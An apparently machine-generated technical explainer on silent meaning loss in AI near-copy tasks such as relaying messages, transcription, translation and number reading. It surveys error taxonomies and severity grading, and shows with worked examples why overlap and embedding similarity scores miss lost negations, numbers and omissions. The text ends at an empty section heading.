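# Detecting silent meaning loss in AI text that barely differs from its source

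## What is silent meaning loss, and where in an assistant does it arise?

Silent meaning loss is a change or omission that alters what a text says while the output still reads well and gives no sign of error. It can occur whenever software repeats a text with small changes, as AI assistants often do when they transcribe speech, pass on messages, correct grammar, translate, and turn meetings into minutes. These tasks should preserve nearly all of the input, so the output can look almost identical to its source and still lack a date, a number, a "not" or the verb that tells the reader what to do.

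Take a traveller who asks an assistant to send this request to a hotel group's booking office:

> Please confirm and then cancel the two rooms booked in Leeds for 14 March.

Here are five versions that might reach the clerk, four of them faulty.

| Version | Text that arrives | What the clerk is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| No date | Please confirm and then cancel the two rooms booked in Leeds. | Cancel the wrong stay, if the traveller has more than one in Leeds |
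| No place | Please confirm and then cancel the two rooms booked for 14 March. | Cancel rooms in another city, if the traveller has some there that night |
| "Ten" for "two" | Please confirm and then cancel the ten rooms booked in Leeds for 14 March. | Search for eight rooms that do not exist, or cancel a colleague's |
| No cancellation | Please confirm the two rooms booked in Leeds for 14 March. | Keep the rooms |
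| Faithful rewording | Cancel both Leeds bookings for 14 March once you have confirmed them. | Cancel the right rooms |

All four faulty versions are grammatical, polite and plausible as requests. Deleting "and then cancel" does the most damage, because the clerk now does the opposite of what the traveller wanted, yet the sentence keeps eleven of the original fourteen words in their original order. The faithful rewording keeps only five ("cancel", "Leeds", "for", "14" and "March"). It may be slightly inexact, since two rooms can be under a single booking, but the clerk would still cancel the right ones.

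The date, the place, the number and the verb are critical details, which are parts of the source whose loss would change what the reader does or believes. An omission leaves out a critical detail, while a substitution replaces it with a different one, such as "ten" for "two". Passing on the traveller's request is a near-copy task because the correct output repeats most of the input. Surface similarity is the number of words or characters that two texts share, regardless of meaning. It is high for all four faulty versions here and low for the good one.

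### What makes a loss silent

Silent errors are easiest to tell apart from announced ones when the output is a structured record. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) started from a café's ordering software, in which a small language model turns what a customer says into such a record. They sort every order into one of four outcomes: the record is correct, the record is malformed and the software rejects it, the model refuses the input as not being an order, or the record is well formed but describes something the customer did not say. They call the last outcome silent.

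On 1,357 human-written pizza and drink orders, one of their models got 85.8% right when it used the benchmark's own notation. It got 10.3% silently wrong and failed visibly on the remaining 3.9%. Nearly three quarters of the errors would therefore have reached the kitchen, and in about a fifth of those the model had added, lost or misplaced a negation such as "no onions". Developers can prevent malformed records by forcing a model to produce only well-formed ones, but a well-formed record can still contain the wrong order.

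The reader of ordinary prose is usually a person, and fluent text can get past a person just as validly formatted text gets past software. An error message, a garbled sentence or a reply that breaks off halfway invites a second look, but "Please confirm the two rooms" reads normally even if the source also gave a date. A loss is silent in this sense when the text itself shows no sign of it, whether or not anyone complains. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, define an invisible failure by the user's reaction: the user gives no overt sign of a problem. A user may ignore garbled text, which makes an obvious failure invisible in their sense, while a traveller who remembers the date may notice a silent omission and protest.

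Invented content, usually called hallucination, is the better-known fault. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are false about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which diverge from the text the model received, and notes that the field's classifications overlap. *HAD* (2025) also lists omission as a kind of hallucination, but only when the task calls for a complete and accurate rendering of the source. That condition is sensible, since a summary may leave out a date that a relayed message must keep.

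Classifying omissions as hallucinations hides a practical difference, though. A suspicious reader can look up an invented claim but has nothing to look up when a claim is omitted. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) describes a user with an attached garage who asks where to set up a generator out of the rain. The assistant replies "Under an eave or awning." The reply leaves out the warning about carbon monoxide, but a fact-checker would find nothing false in it. Substitutions fall between the two. "Ten" is an invented number in a way, but the clerk could only discover that by seeing the original request.

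### Where assistants repeat text

An assistant may copy a spoken request several times before acting on it. The first copy is a transcript, which can drop every "um" but must keep the names, numbers, negations and verbs that carry the request. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) compares two one-word automatic speech recognition (ASR) errors in "Set the temperature to 22." Transcribing "the" as "a" doesn't change the command to the thermostat, but transcribing "22" as "32" does. Such errors also happen outside the laboratory. In a TED talk transcript printed in *SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a commercial recogniser turned "you have not changed the story" into "you have changed the story".

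Many assistants then rewrite the request before acting on it. When a user spreads a request over several turns of a chat, the software condenses the turns into one self-contained question for a database or search engine, and that question must keep every condition the user has set. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, name Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, Microsoft's Fabric data agent and the developer toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex among the products that do this. They also tested how condensing affects accuracy, using four models and database questions in which the user had clarified one point. The models answered 80.7% of questions correctly when the clarification was added as a clause to the original wording, and 10.5 percentage points fewer when a model had condensed everything into a single new sentence. Among the rewrites that led to a wrong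 answer where the original request would have led to a right one, only 12% had lost the clarified point. Most had instead lost a formula, an output column or a link between two tables, none of which was under discussion.

When an assistant relays a message, it must keep the sender's action, time and place, even though the pronouns have to change. For example, "Tell Priya I'll pick her up at six" should arrive as "I'll pick you up at six". *Sound Natural* (Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) treats this task as minimal rewording.

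An assistant that answers by voice has to turn each date, amount or code into words with the same value, a step engineers call text normalization. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) call fluent but wrong readings "unrecoverable errors", such as reading 1,234,567 with "five hundred seventy six" at the end. They also report that a frontier model has practically solved the naming of numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the number words of six invented languages from a few dozen examples of each, and its only mismatches with the answer key came from bugs in the researchers' set-up.

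Dedicated speech synthesisers still misread many numbers and codes. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) compares six of them on a diagnostic set of items such as numbers, prices, codes and formulas. The best one overall read 65.7% of the English cases correctly, with 78.2% for numbers, dates and times and 61.5% for codes and addresses. Everyday text is presumably easier than a test set full of Roman numerals and chemical formulas, but codes are what callers ring up about. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench* that a voice agent can make every change in the booking system correctly and then misread the confirmation code to the customer.

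A translation copies written text, and it must keep names, negations, and quantities with their units, so that a reader of either language would act in the same way. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a Danish version of a law question in which a plot of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the land. In a Romanian arithmetic problem, the price of a pound of almonds became the price of a kilogram. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, use the term "critical meaning errors" for a class that includes inverted intent, distorted facts, and translations that introduce social bias.

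Meaning can be lost even in polishing a draft, which ought to be the safest of these jobs. The polished text must claim exactly as much as the draft did, and in the same direction. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) gives the example of a mineral that holds "roughly 1.5 percent water". If "roughly" becomes "exactly", a true value of 1.49 percent, which fitted the draft, now refutes the sentence. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a student essay arguing that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude Haiku model, instructed to correct only the grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The essay still concluded that America was not ready for the cars, but the reason it gave was now in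 their favour.

When an assistant edits a document, it must leave everything outside the requested change as it was. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which follows files through long series of edits in 52 professional fields, describes the errors that LLMs introduce as sparse but severe. Someone who checks only a page or two of a file can easily miss sparse errors.

A write-up of a conversation must preserve what people decided, the figures they agreed on and who promised to do what. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting understanding, extracted mismatches from one system's transcripts, and roughly two thirds of them involved names, numbers and dates, or specialist terms. In one meeting, the software assigned a task to a person whose name it had made up, until voice identification restored the task to its owner. Assistants also write up their own conversations,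 which developers call context compaction. *SELD* (2026) uses "silent evidence loss" for compression that removes key evidence without changing the model's answer.

### Slots, embeddings and other basic terms

Detecting these losses by machine requires a few ideas from language technology. The oldest is the slot, a named field that a dialogue system fills with a value. The traveller's request might fill four slots: action = cancel, rooms = 2, place = Leeds, date = 14 March. An omission shows up as an empty slot and a substitution as a wrong value. Some sentences fit this scheme badly. "Confirm and then cancel" contains two actions in a particular order, and a record with only one action field has no room for the confirmation.

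An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, that stands for a text. A language model computes it, and texts with similar content tend to receive similar lists. Wang and colleagues, for instance, run a sentence through the model BERT, which gives one list for each word or piece of a word, and take the average. Cosine similarity compares two such lists by the angle between them:

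cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom line is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it gives 0. A value of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction, which is the highest similarity two texts can have on this measure.

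Roughly, one text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. Requests are not true or false, so it helps to read the example as "the traveller wants the clerk to confirm and then cancel the two rooms". The source and the faithful rewording entail each other. If "two" becomes "ten", neither text entails the other. If the output omits the cancellation, the source still entails it on a literal reading, because someone who wants the clerk to confirm and then cancel the rooms does want the clerk to confirm them, but the output does not entail the source. A check that tests only whether the output follows from the source will therefore pass this omission, the most harmful of the four errors.

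An LLM judge is a language model that receives a source, another model's output and an instruction, and returns a verdict on the output. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a transcript means the same as the reference. The judge is instructed to ignore filler words and punctuation, and several votes are taken to make the result more stable. A judge can detect a change and still approve the output. In one of Kaliutau's trials, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash approved a rewritten passage even though its explanation described a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

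Any check will also flag some faultless outputs, and the share of faultless outputs it flags is its false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, even a low rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose an assistant relays 1,000 messages, 20 of them faulty, and a check catches all 20 with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flags 49 of the 980 good messages, so 49 of its 69 warnings are wrong. False alarms can also affect some users more than others. The most accurate parser that Ahmed and colleagues trained refused 6.1% of genuine orders that contained a greeting, a "please" or a "thank you", compared with 2.6% of other genuine orders, because its artificial training orders contained no such courtesies.

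## Which details go missing or change, and which losses matter most?

Most losses in near-copy tasks belong to a few recurring types. Suppose an assistant has to pass this message to the front desk of a clinic:

> Dr Shah may be late. Do not start the 3:15 scan without her, and book two nurses.

The table below lists seven separate changes to the message and names each one under three kinds of scheme. A slot-based scheme compares the output with a list of fields and their values. *MISMATCH* (Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) defines thirteen types of difference between a machine's text and a reference text. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) defines ten errors for summaries of conversations, so the last column treats the message as one turn in a conversation.

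| Error | Change | Slot-based | MISMATCH | DIAL-SUMMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | "and book two nurses" disappears | Missing | Missing information | Missed conversation |
| Wrong value | "two nurses" becomes "three nurses" | Wrong value | Numerical | Changed meaning |
| Wrong entity | "Dr Shah" becomes "Dr Shaw" | Wrong value | Entity | Changed meaning |
| Changed verb | "start" becomes "finish" | Wrong value | Predicate | Changed meaning |
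| Lost negation | "Do not start" becomes "Start" | Wrong value, if a field records it | Negation | Changed meaning |
| Changed time | "3:15" becomes "3:50" | Wrong value | Spatial/temporal, or numerical | Changed meaning |
| Hardened certainty | "may be late" becomes "will be late" | No type | No type | Changed meaning |

A verb can also vanish altogether, as "cancel" did from the hotel request, and then counts as an omission.

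### Where the schemes disagree

DIAL-SUMMER labels six of the seven changes as changed meaning. One of its examples is a steak and mushroom recipe that becomes steak and tofu, which MISMATCH would class as an entity error. Ramnath and colleagues reserve several other labels for faults that arise when a conversation becomes a report, such as swapped speakers, turns in the wrong order, or a speaker's claim presented as fact. Those distinctions are useful for meeting minutes, but a count of changed meanings won't show a developer whether a summariser gets dates wrong more often than names.

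The MISMATCH types are finer, but they overlap. A wrong time written in digits is both a numerical and a temporal error. Murugesan and colleagues also made some of their artificial entity errors by changing the order of the objects, so changing "Priya owes Tom £20" to "Tom owes Priya £20" would presumably count as an entity error. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) has a separate category for reversed relations and lets one output belong to several categories. Ramnath and colleagues wanted to avoid such overlaps, and criticise an earlier scheme because almost any error could also count as a "contradiction". Their own scheme still has an overlap, because a summary that skips a whole turn must also miss a detail.

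The sharpest disagreement is about omissions. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators check 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B had written of conversations between a person and an assistant. At least one turn went unmentioned in 29.7% of the summaries, and at least one detail was missing from 73.4%. They call the second standard, which counts any missing detail, extremely harsh. That is true for summaries, because they should leave things out and readers differ on what is necessary, but the standard is roughly right for a relayed message or a grammar correction.

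Slot-based schemes differ on repetition. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, use this slot error rate:

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots in the input

*Learning from Mistakes* (Reed, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) adds repetitions to the errors counted in the numerator. The hotel request had four slots, so a version without the date scores 0.25 on both formulas. A version that mentions Leeds twice and keeps everything else scores 0 on the first formula and 0.25 on the second, which therefore counts a repetition as heavily as a missing date. The rate can also exceed 1, as it does for a restaurant description in the paper that scores 1.17 because it has more errors than slots.

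Neither scheme has a natural place for certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray report that mentions a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A small Qwen model paraphrased the sentence and named the disease as the cause. A slot check would pass the paraphrase because the finding and the disease are both there. Most of the five models that Belem and colleagues tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it.

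Kaliutau suggests looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out, a test that does not depend on the label. Changing "Dr Shah may be late" to "Dr Shah will be late", for example, rules out her arriving on time. Detecting weakened certainty means looking for a situation that the rewrite allows and the source rules out.

### Missing details in restaurant descriptions

Much of the early evidence on omissions comes from software that turned lists of facts into sentences. Dušek and colleagues studied systems that described a restaurant from up to eight attributes, such as its price range and area. These systems were small neural networks that predate today's large language models, so their error rates are out of date. The pattern of errors is still instructive because the researchers could trace it to a cause.

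Crowd workers had written the training descriptions carelessly. One description of a coffee shop left out that it stood by the river, and another moved it to the city centre. The slot error rate of the training set was 17.7%. To clean the data, Dušek and colleagues wrote a script that searched each description for phrases expressing each attribute, then corrected the attribute list to match the text. They trained a generator named TGen on the original data, on fully cleaned data and on two partly cleaned versions, and checked 100 outputs from each by hand.

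| Training data | Missing details | Added details | Wrong values | Slightly clumsy wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Only additions corrected | 23 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Only omissions corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fully cleaned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All 22 errors of meaning in the first row were omissions, and such errors almost disappeared once the training examples no longer contained omissions. On the whole test set, cleaning the training data cut TGen's slot error rate from 4.27% to 0.12%. The rate for a second system, which also produced many wrong values, fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so bad examples were not the only cause. The test inputs also averaged 6.9 slots, compared with 5.5 in the training inputs, and Dušek and colleagues suggest that this extra length may also have encouraged omissions.

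Reed and colleagues likewise found that deletions were the most frequent error in restaurant descriptions. But Dušek and colleagues point out that studies of translation, image captions and sports reports had mostly reported invented content, so these findings don't show that machines generally omit more than they invent. They also cite a collection of paraphrases in which people dropped about 5% of the details and changed about 10%.

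Which kinds of error are most common depends on the model as well as the task. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines AI translations of Buddhist texts from Pali into English, concentrating on those that differed most from existing translations. Omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error, accounting for 52 of 169 cases. But Grok 4.3 produced 48 of those 52, while GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors of any kind.

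### Reading numbers, dates and currencies aloud

Substitutions have been the main problem in text normalization. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, trained neural networks on 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia. The correct spoken forms came from Kestrel, Google's system of largely hand-written rules. One network got 99.3% of about 92,000 test items right.

That figure overstates how well the network converts text, since almost 93% of the items were ordinary words and punctuation marks, which need no conversion. The network got about one in eighteen of the remaining items wrong. It converted "60" to "six" and "£900 million" to "nine hundred million euros". A second design reached 99.7% overall but still changed a November date to October and converted "2 mA" (two milliamperes) to "two million liters".

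Sproat and Jaitly attribute the wrong units to a usual strength of neural networks, grouping words that occur in similar contexts. Pounds and euros both follow amounts of money, so a network can swap them and still produce a good phrase. Their first design included a separate language model to choose the most likely wording, but it could not repair such errors because "twenty seconds" is as fluent as "twenty kilograms". A grammar of about 150 lines that listed the allowed readings of money and measurements did help. It let the network choose between "kilogram" and "kilograms" for "kg" but strongly biased it against any other unit.

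In 2022 Sproat challenged the field to build a purely neural system free of "unrecoverable errors". Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Chat About Boring Problems* that such errors had already become very rare. They call an error unrecoverable if it prevents a listener from working out the original text, as when 556 is read as "three hundred and fifty six". Reading a date of birth digit by digit is awkward but recoverable, because the listener can still work out the date.

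Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Kestrel on 7,551 sentences. GPT-4 made 108 errors in total and Kestrel made 174, but nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's. For example, GPT-4 read the code "004913" as "four zero four nine one three", while Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". The comparison covered only cases where the two systems differed, so it did not count errors that both made. Zhang and colleagues stress that GPT-4 made fewer errors overall and that its nine unrecoverable errors amount to about 0.1% of the outputs. For a service that reads out account numbers, though, Kestrel's record looks better. The disagreement is mainly about whether a rare, misleading error should outweigh many awkward ones.

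In October 2026, Li and Sproat returned to one part of the problem, naming whole numbers. They invented six languages so that no model could have seen the number words during training. The languages share a basic vocabulary but combine it by different rules. In one, 2022 is "kei kero keifti sei", built much as in English. In another it is "kei kero sei pa keifti", with the units before the tens as in German. After studying a short list of examples, each model had to name the same 500 unseen numbers in every language, once by reasoning directly and once by writing a program.

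Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrote programs that got almost no number completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made no errors in four of the languages. The answer key for the other two mistakenly applied a special word order, meant only for the multiplier "one", to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163. The examples that might have revealed this were missing by accident, and Opus had applied the more natural rule.

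Number naming is practically solved, but the test stopped at 999,999 and left out currencies, dates, units and codes, where the networks of 2016 made their most misleading errors. It also had no items that depended on context, such as "1/4", which can be a date or a fraction. Even with no errors in 500 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That would be low for a person, but a busy telephone service could still misread many amounts a day.

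### Why a small change can be the worse one

The severity of a loss depends on what the reader would do or believe as a result, not on how many words or characters change. Changing one letter turns "The clinic is now taking new patients" into "The clinic is not taking new patients". But a message can lose "I hope you had a good holiday and that the house move went smoothly" without affecting what the recipient has to do.

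Newspaper corrections show that small errors can matter, since an editor judged each one worth correcting in public. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, of which 121 concerned words, 79 concerned numbers, and only 30 required rewriting a phrase. People made these errors, but they would mislead readers just as much if software had made them. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that in a hand-checked sample of errors from machine-simplified text, 91.8% of the substitutions substantially altered the main idea.

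Some details, such as email addresses, must be copied exactly. *Do Not Change Me* (2025) tests whether translation systems do this, counting the single-character edits between a faulty copy and the original and treating missing items separately. Google Translate was the most prone to one-character errors. These errors have the lowest possible edit count, but they can do more harm than an omission. If an email address is missing, the recipient will probably ask for it, but if one letter is wrong, a confidential reply may go to a stranger.

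*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of English–German translation errors, scores each error's severity, its extent and how hard it is to spot on separate scales from 1 to 5. A lost "not" could score 1 for extent, because it affects a single word, and 5 for severity, because it reverses the meaning.

Even a separate severity score leaves out the reader's circumstances. The missing date in the hotel request matters only if the traveller has another booking in Leeds, and a grader can't tell that from either text.

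### How people grade severity, and how far they agree

Translation research has the most developed grading systems. In the best known, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional annotators label each error with a category and a severity. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses the standard MQM weights, which are 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for punctuation. A translation with six awkward phrases, each a minor error, therefore gets a worse score than one whose only error is a reversed instruction, which is a major error.

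Definitions of minor and major errors are usually brief. *Pearmut* (2026), in its instructions to annotators, defines an error as minor if the style, grammar or word choice could be better, and major if the meaning changes significantly or becomes hard to understand. An omission leaves nothing in the translation to highlight, so annotators mark a "missing" tag at the end of the sentence instead. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a five-point scale in place of the two grades. Serious distortions of meaning score 4 or 5, readability problems 2 or 3, and arguable faults 1.

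Another approach is to judge an error's severity by its type. Chopra and colleagues' prompt for detecting critical translation errors lists five types: toxic content, safety risks, names, reversed or altered sentiment and negation, and numbers, dates or units. Such a list is easy to apply, but the loss of "and then cancel" fits none of the five types, and every wrong number counts as critical, even if little depends on it. Annotators who judge each case individually don't give all errors of the same type the same severity. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that they graded 19.0% of errors in names as major in English–Russian data, 38.2% in Hebrew–English, and all fifteen in English–Spanish. Their grades still depend partly on type, since they graded only one of several thousand style errors in a set of English–German translations as major.

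Annotators often disagree about what is wrong. Almaghout and colleagues compared three independent rounds of annotation of the same translations, scoring agreement between two annotators from 0 (no errors in common) to 1 (all errors matching). Agreement was 0.51 for any overlapping error, 0.45 for major errors, 0.36 for omissions and 0.33 for minor errors. Agreement on which passages contained no error was only 0.10. Most of the passages were long, and agreement would presumably be higher on a one-line message. Scoring rules can also hide disagreement about severity. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a measure that gives half credit when two annotators highlight the same characters but rate the error's severity differently.

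Changes in certainty are even harder to judge. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, using 240 pairs in all. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers customarily require for tentative conclusions. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by planting the errors, as Kaliutau did with 80 changes to possibility, frequency and precision, all picked by a single annotator. They then know which words changed, but must still judge how much each change matters.

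## Why do similarity scores miss these errors?

Human grading is slow and annotators often disagree, so developers often compare two texts with an automatic similarity score. Many of these scores measure how much of the source's wording remains, which is a poor guide to whether the meaning is the same, as the hotel request shows.

### Overlap, edit distance and BLEU

The simplest score, word-set overlap (the Jaccard index), is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The hotel request has 14 distinct words. Changing "two" to "ten" leaves 13 shared words out of 15, or 0.87, and dropping "and then cancel" leaves 11 out of 14, or 0.79. The faithful rewording ("Cancel both Leeds bookings for 14 March once you have confirmed them") shares only 5 out of 21, or 0.24.

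Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Counted in words, it is 1 for "ten" and 3 for the lost cancellation. For the faithful rewording it is 14, the same as for an unrelated sentence of that length, because the shared words have moved too far to lower the count.

BLEU, a score from translation research, also looks at word order. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, give the general formula, which in its usual form is:

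BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the source, p₂ is the share of its two-word runs, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It is 1 when the output is longer than the source and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the number of words in the output and r the number in the source. The request without the cancellation keeps 11 of 11 single words, 9 of 10 pairs, 7 of 9 triples and 6 of 8 runs of four. The fourth root of the product of these shares is 0.85, and the penalty for having 11 words instead of 14 is 0.76, so BLEU is 0.85 × 0.76 = 0.65. The faithful rewording shares no run of four words with the source, so its score is 0, or slightly more in programs that replace zeros with a small number.

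| Version | Word-set overlap | Word edits | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten" for "two" | 0.87 | 1 | 0.78 |
| No place | 0.86 | 2 | 0.71 |
| No date | 0.79 | 3 | 0.76 |
| No cancellation | 0.79 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Faithful rewording | 0.24 | 14 | 0 |

All three scores rank the version with "ten" highest and the faithful rewording lowest. BLEU scores the version missing the date higher than the one missing the place only because the date came at the end of the sentence, where removing it doesn't interrupt a sequence of words. For each score, any cutoff that accepts the faithful rewording also accepts all four faulty versions.

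Other overlap scores have the same problem. ROUGE measures how much of the source the output covers. When it compares single words, it gives 0.93 for "ten", 0.79 for the lost cancellation and 0.36 for the rewording. chrF compares short runs of characters, so it gives the rewording some credit for "confirmed" and "bookings". But it penalizes the change between "two" and "ten" only slightly, because the words differ by just two characters.

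### Why embeddings often repeat the mistake

Embeddings should do better in principle, because a model can give "bookings" and "rooms booked" similar lists of numbers. But if a sentence's list is the average of its words' lists, changing one word out of fourteen changes the average only a little. The change is even smaller if the new word occurs in the same contexts as the old one, as "two" and "ten" do.

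Researchers test embeddings against human ratings that penalize lost or changed information only moderately. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, on which two texts get 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. A model that matched these ratings perfectly would give a message that had lost its date a middling score rather than a low one.

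Cao compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase about a polar bear study, which people had rated 0.96 for similarity. Across nine embedding models, cosine similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher, and one scored the two equally.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from a long sentence about grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. "Very well" also changes the meaning, since it raises the certainty a little, but it plainly changes it less than "not" does.

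Individual examples can make embeddings look worse than they are. Across all the pairs that people rated as very similar, Cao's models scored the true paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time. That is far better than chance, but a check that gets nearly a quarter of these choices wrong is not much use on a relayed message.

Some of the missing information is present in the embedding but has little influence on the cosine. Cao measured how much each number in the embedding helped separate paraphrases from negations and gave the helpful ones more weight. On a harder test that mixed negations with opposites, where guessing gets 33%, the reweighting raised the models' average accuracy from 59% to 74% after only 200 training examples.

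Cosine also lacks a fixed scale. For pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most of Cao's models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 models gave 0.6 or more. A cosine of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that a text is 90% right. This matters when cosines are reported beside accuracies. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) scores yes-or-no fields from medical reports by accuracy and free-text fields, such as the type of disease, by cosine, and then averages them. A hospital can't work out from the score of 0.90 for disease type in English reports how many diagnoses were wrong.

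### Numbers that look alike

In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 embedding models in September 2026 on short phrases such as "5 meters". Two of the most downloaded models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres.

To find out why, Opitz and Michail drew 100 random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. For every pair, they compared the cosine with the difference in size and with the edit distance, counted in characters and in the pieces each model splits text into. In 19 of the 24 models, cosine tracked how similarly the numbers were written more closely than how close they were in size. The gap was widest for Google's EmbeddingGemma, whose cosines had a rank correlation of 0.52 with similarity in characters and 0.03 with closeness in size.

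A message needs the exact number, not just a close one. "Three nurses" is wrong if the sender asked for two, and Opitz and Michail accept that attention to digits can help with dates and product codes. Their test of measurement units is stronger evidence of a problem. One metre and 100 centimetres are the same length, so their cosine should be near 1, but in the two models Opitz and Michail examined most closely, the cosines for such pairs varied with the unit and the amount. A check based on these cosines could reject a correct conversion and pass a wrong one.

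Reweighting helped much less with physical size than with negation. When Opitz and Michail trained a simple model to pick out the useful entries, the average correlation with size rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

### Do the tests exaggerate the problem?

Researchers have known about this weakness for years. In 2022 Karpinska and colleagues released DEMETR, and Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou released ACES. Both datasets pair good translations with ones that contain a planted error, often very small. A metric passes an item if it scores the good translation higher. In 2023 Anschütz, Lozano and Groh retrained BLEURT, a learned metric, on negated sentences to make NegBLEURT. Cao used their software to produce the negated sentences.

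Small planted errors show whether a score drops when a text is damaged, but not whether it stays high for a faithful rewording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that tests that add rewordings carelessly confuse meaning with word overlap. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by choosing new words. In Frias's own test sentences, natural reversals had a word-set overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had about 0.06. If a score is then higher for the reversals, the test can't show whether the score is insensitive to meaning or merely responds to overlap.

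Frias separated meaning from wording by varying each independently. A shortened hotel request, "Cancel the two rooms in Leeds", illustrates the four kinds of variant. Each number is a variant's word-set overlap with that request.

| | Most words kept | Few words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Cancel those two rooms in Leeds. (0.71) | We no longer need our Leeds booking. (0.08) |
| Opposite meaning | Keep the two rooms in Leeds. (0.71) | We do still need our Leeds booking. (0.08) |

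Comparing "Keep the two rooms in Leeds" with "We no longer need our Leeds booking" is a careless test because the meaning and the word overlap change together. A fair test avoids this by comparing variants within a column.

Frias built two sets of 40 pairs, each made by pairing ten original texts with four variants apiece. The first set was for judging whether two hypotheses were really different, and the second was for judging whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. Frias matched the overlaps before running any embedding model, then tested seven models in nine configurations.

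The results use AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful version gets a higher cosine than a randomly chosen faulty one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value of 0 means that every faulty version scores higher than every faithful one, as happened with word overlap in the hotel example.

When word overlap was not held constant, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases and never above 0.04. With overlap held constant, the same configurations ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each set. The best two did better on pairs that kept most of the original words, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90. So at least the better embedding models can represent negation to some degree.

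Word overlap can also make a similarity score look more accurate than it is. Kersting and colleagues asked a language model to reword sentences from US federal regulations, either very lightly or in a way that clearly changed the meaning. A search by cosine similarity separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.92. But the model was told to keep the faithful versions close to the original wording, so they presumably shared more words with the source than the contradictions did. Kersting and colleagues say that their contradictions may be easy to detect and that the results for such simple methods are optimistic.

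### What remains after the correction

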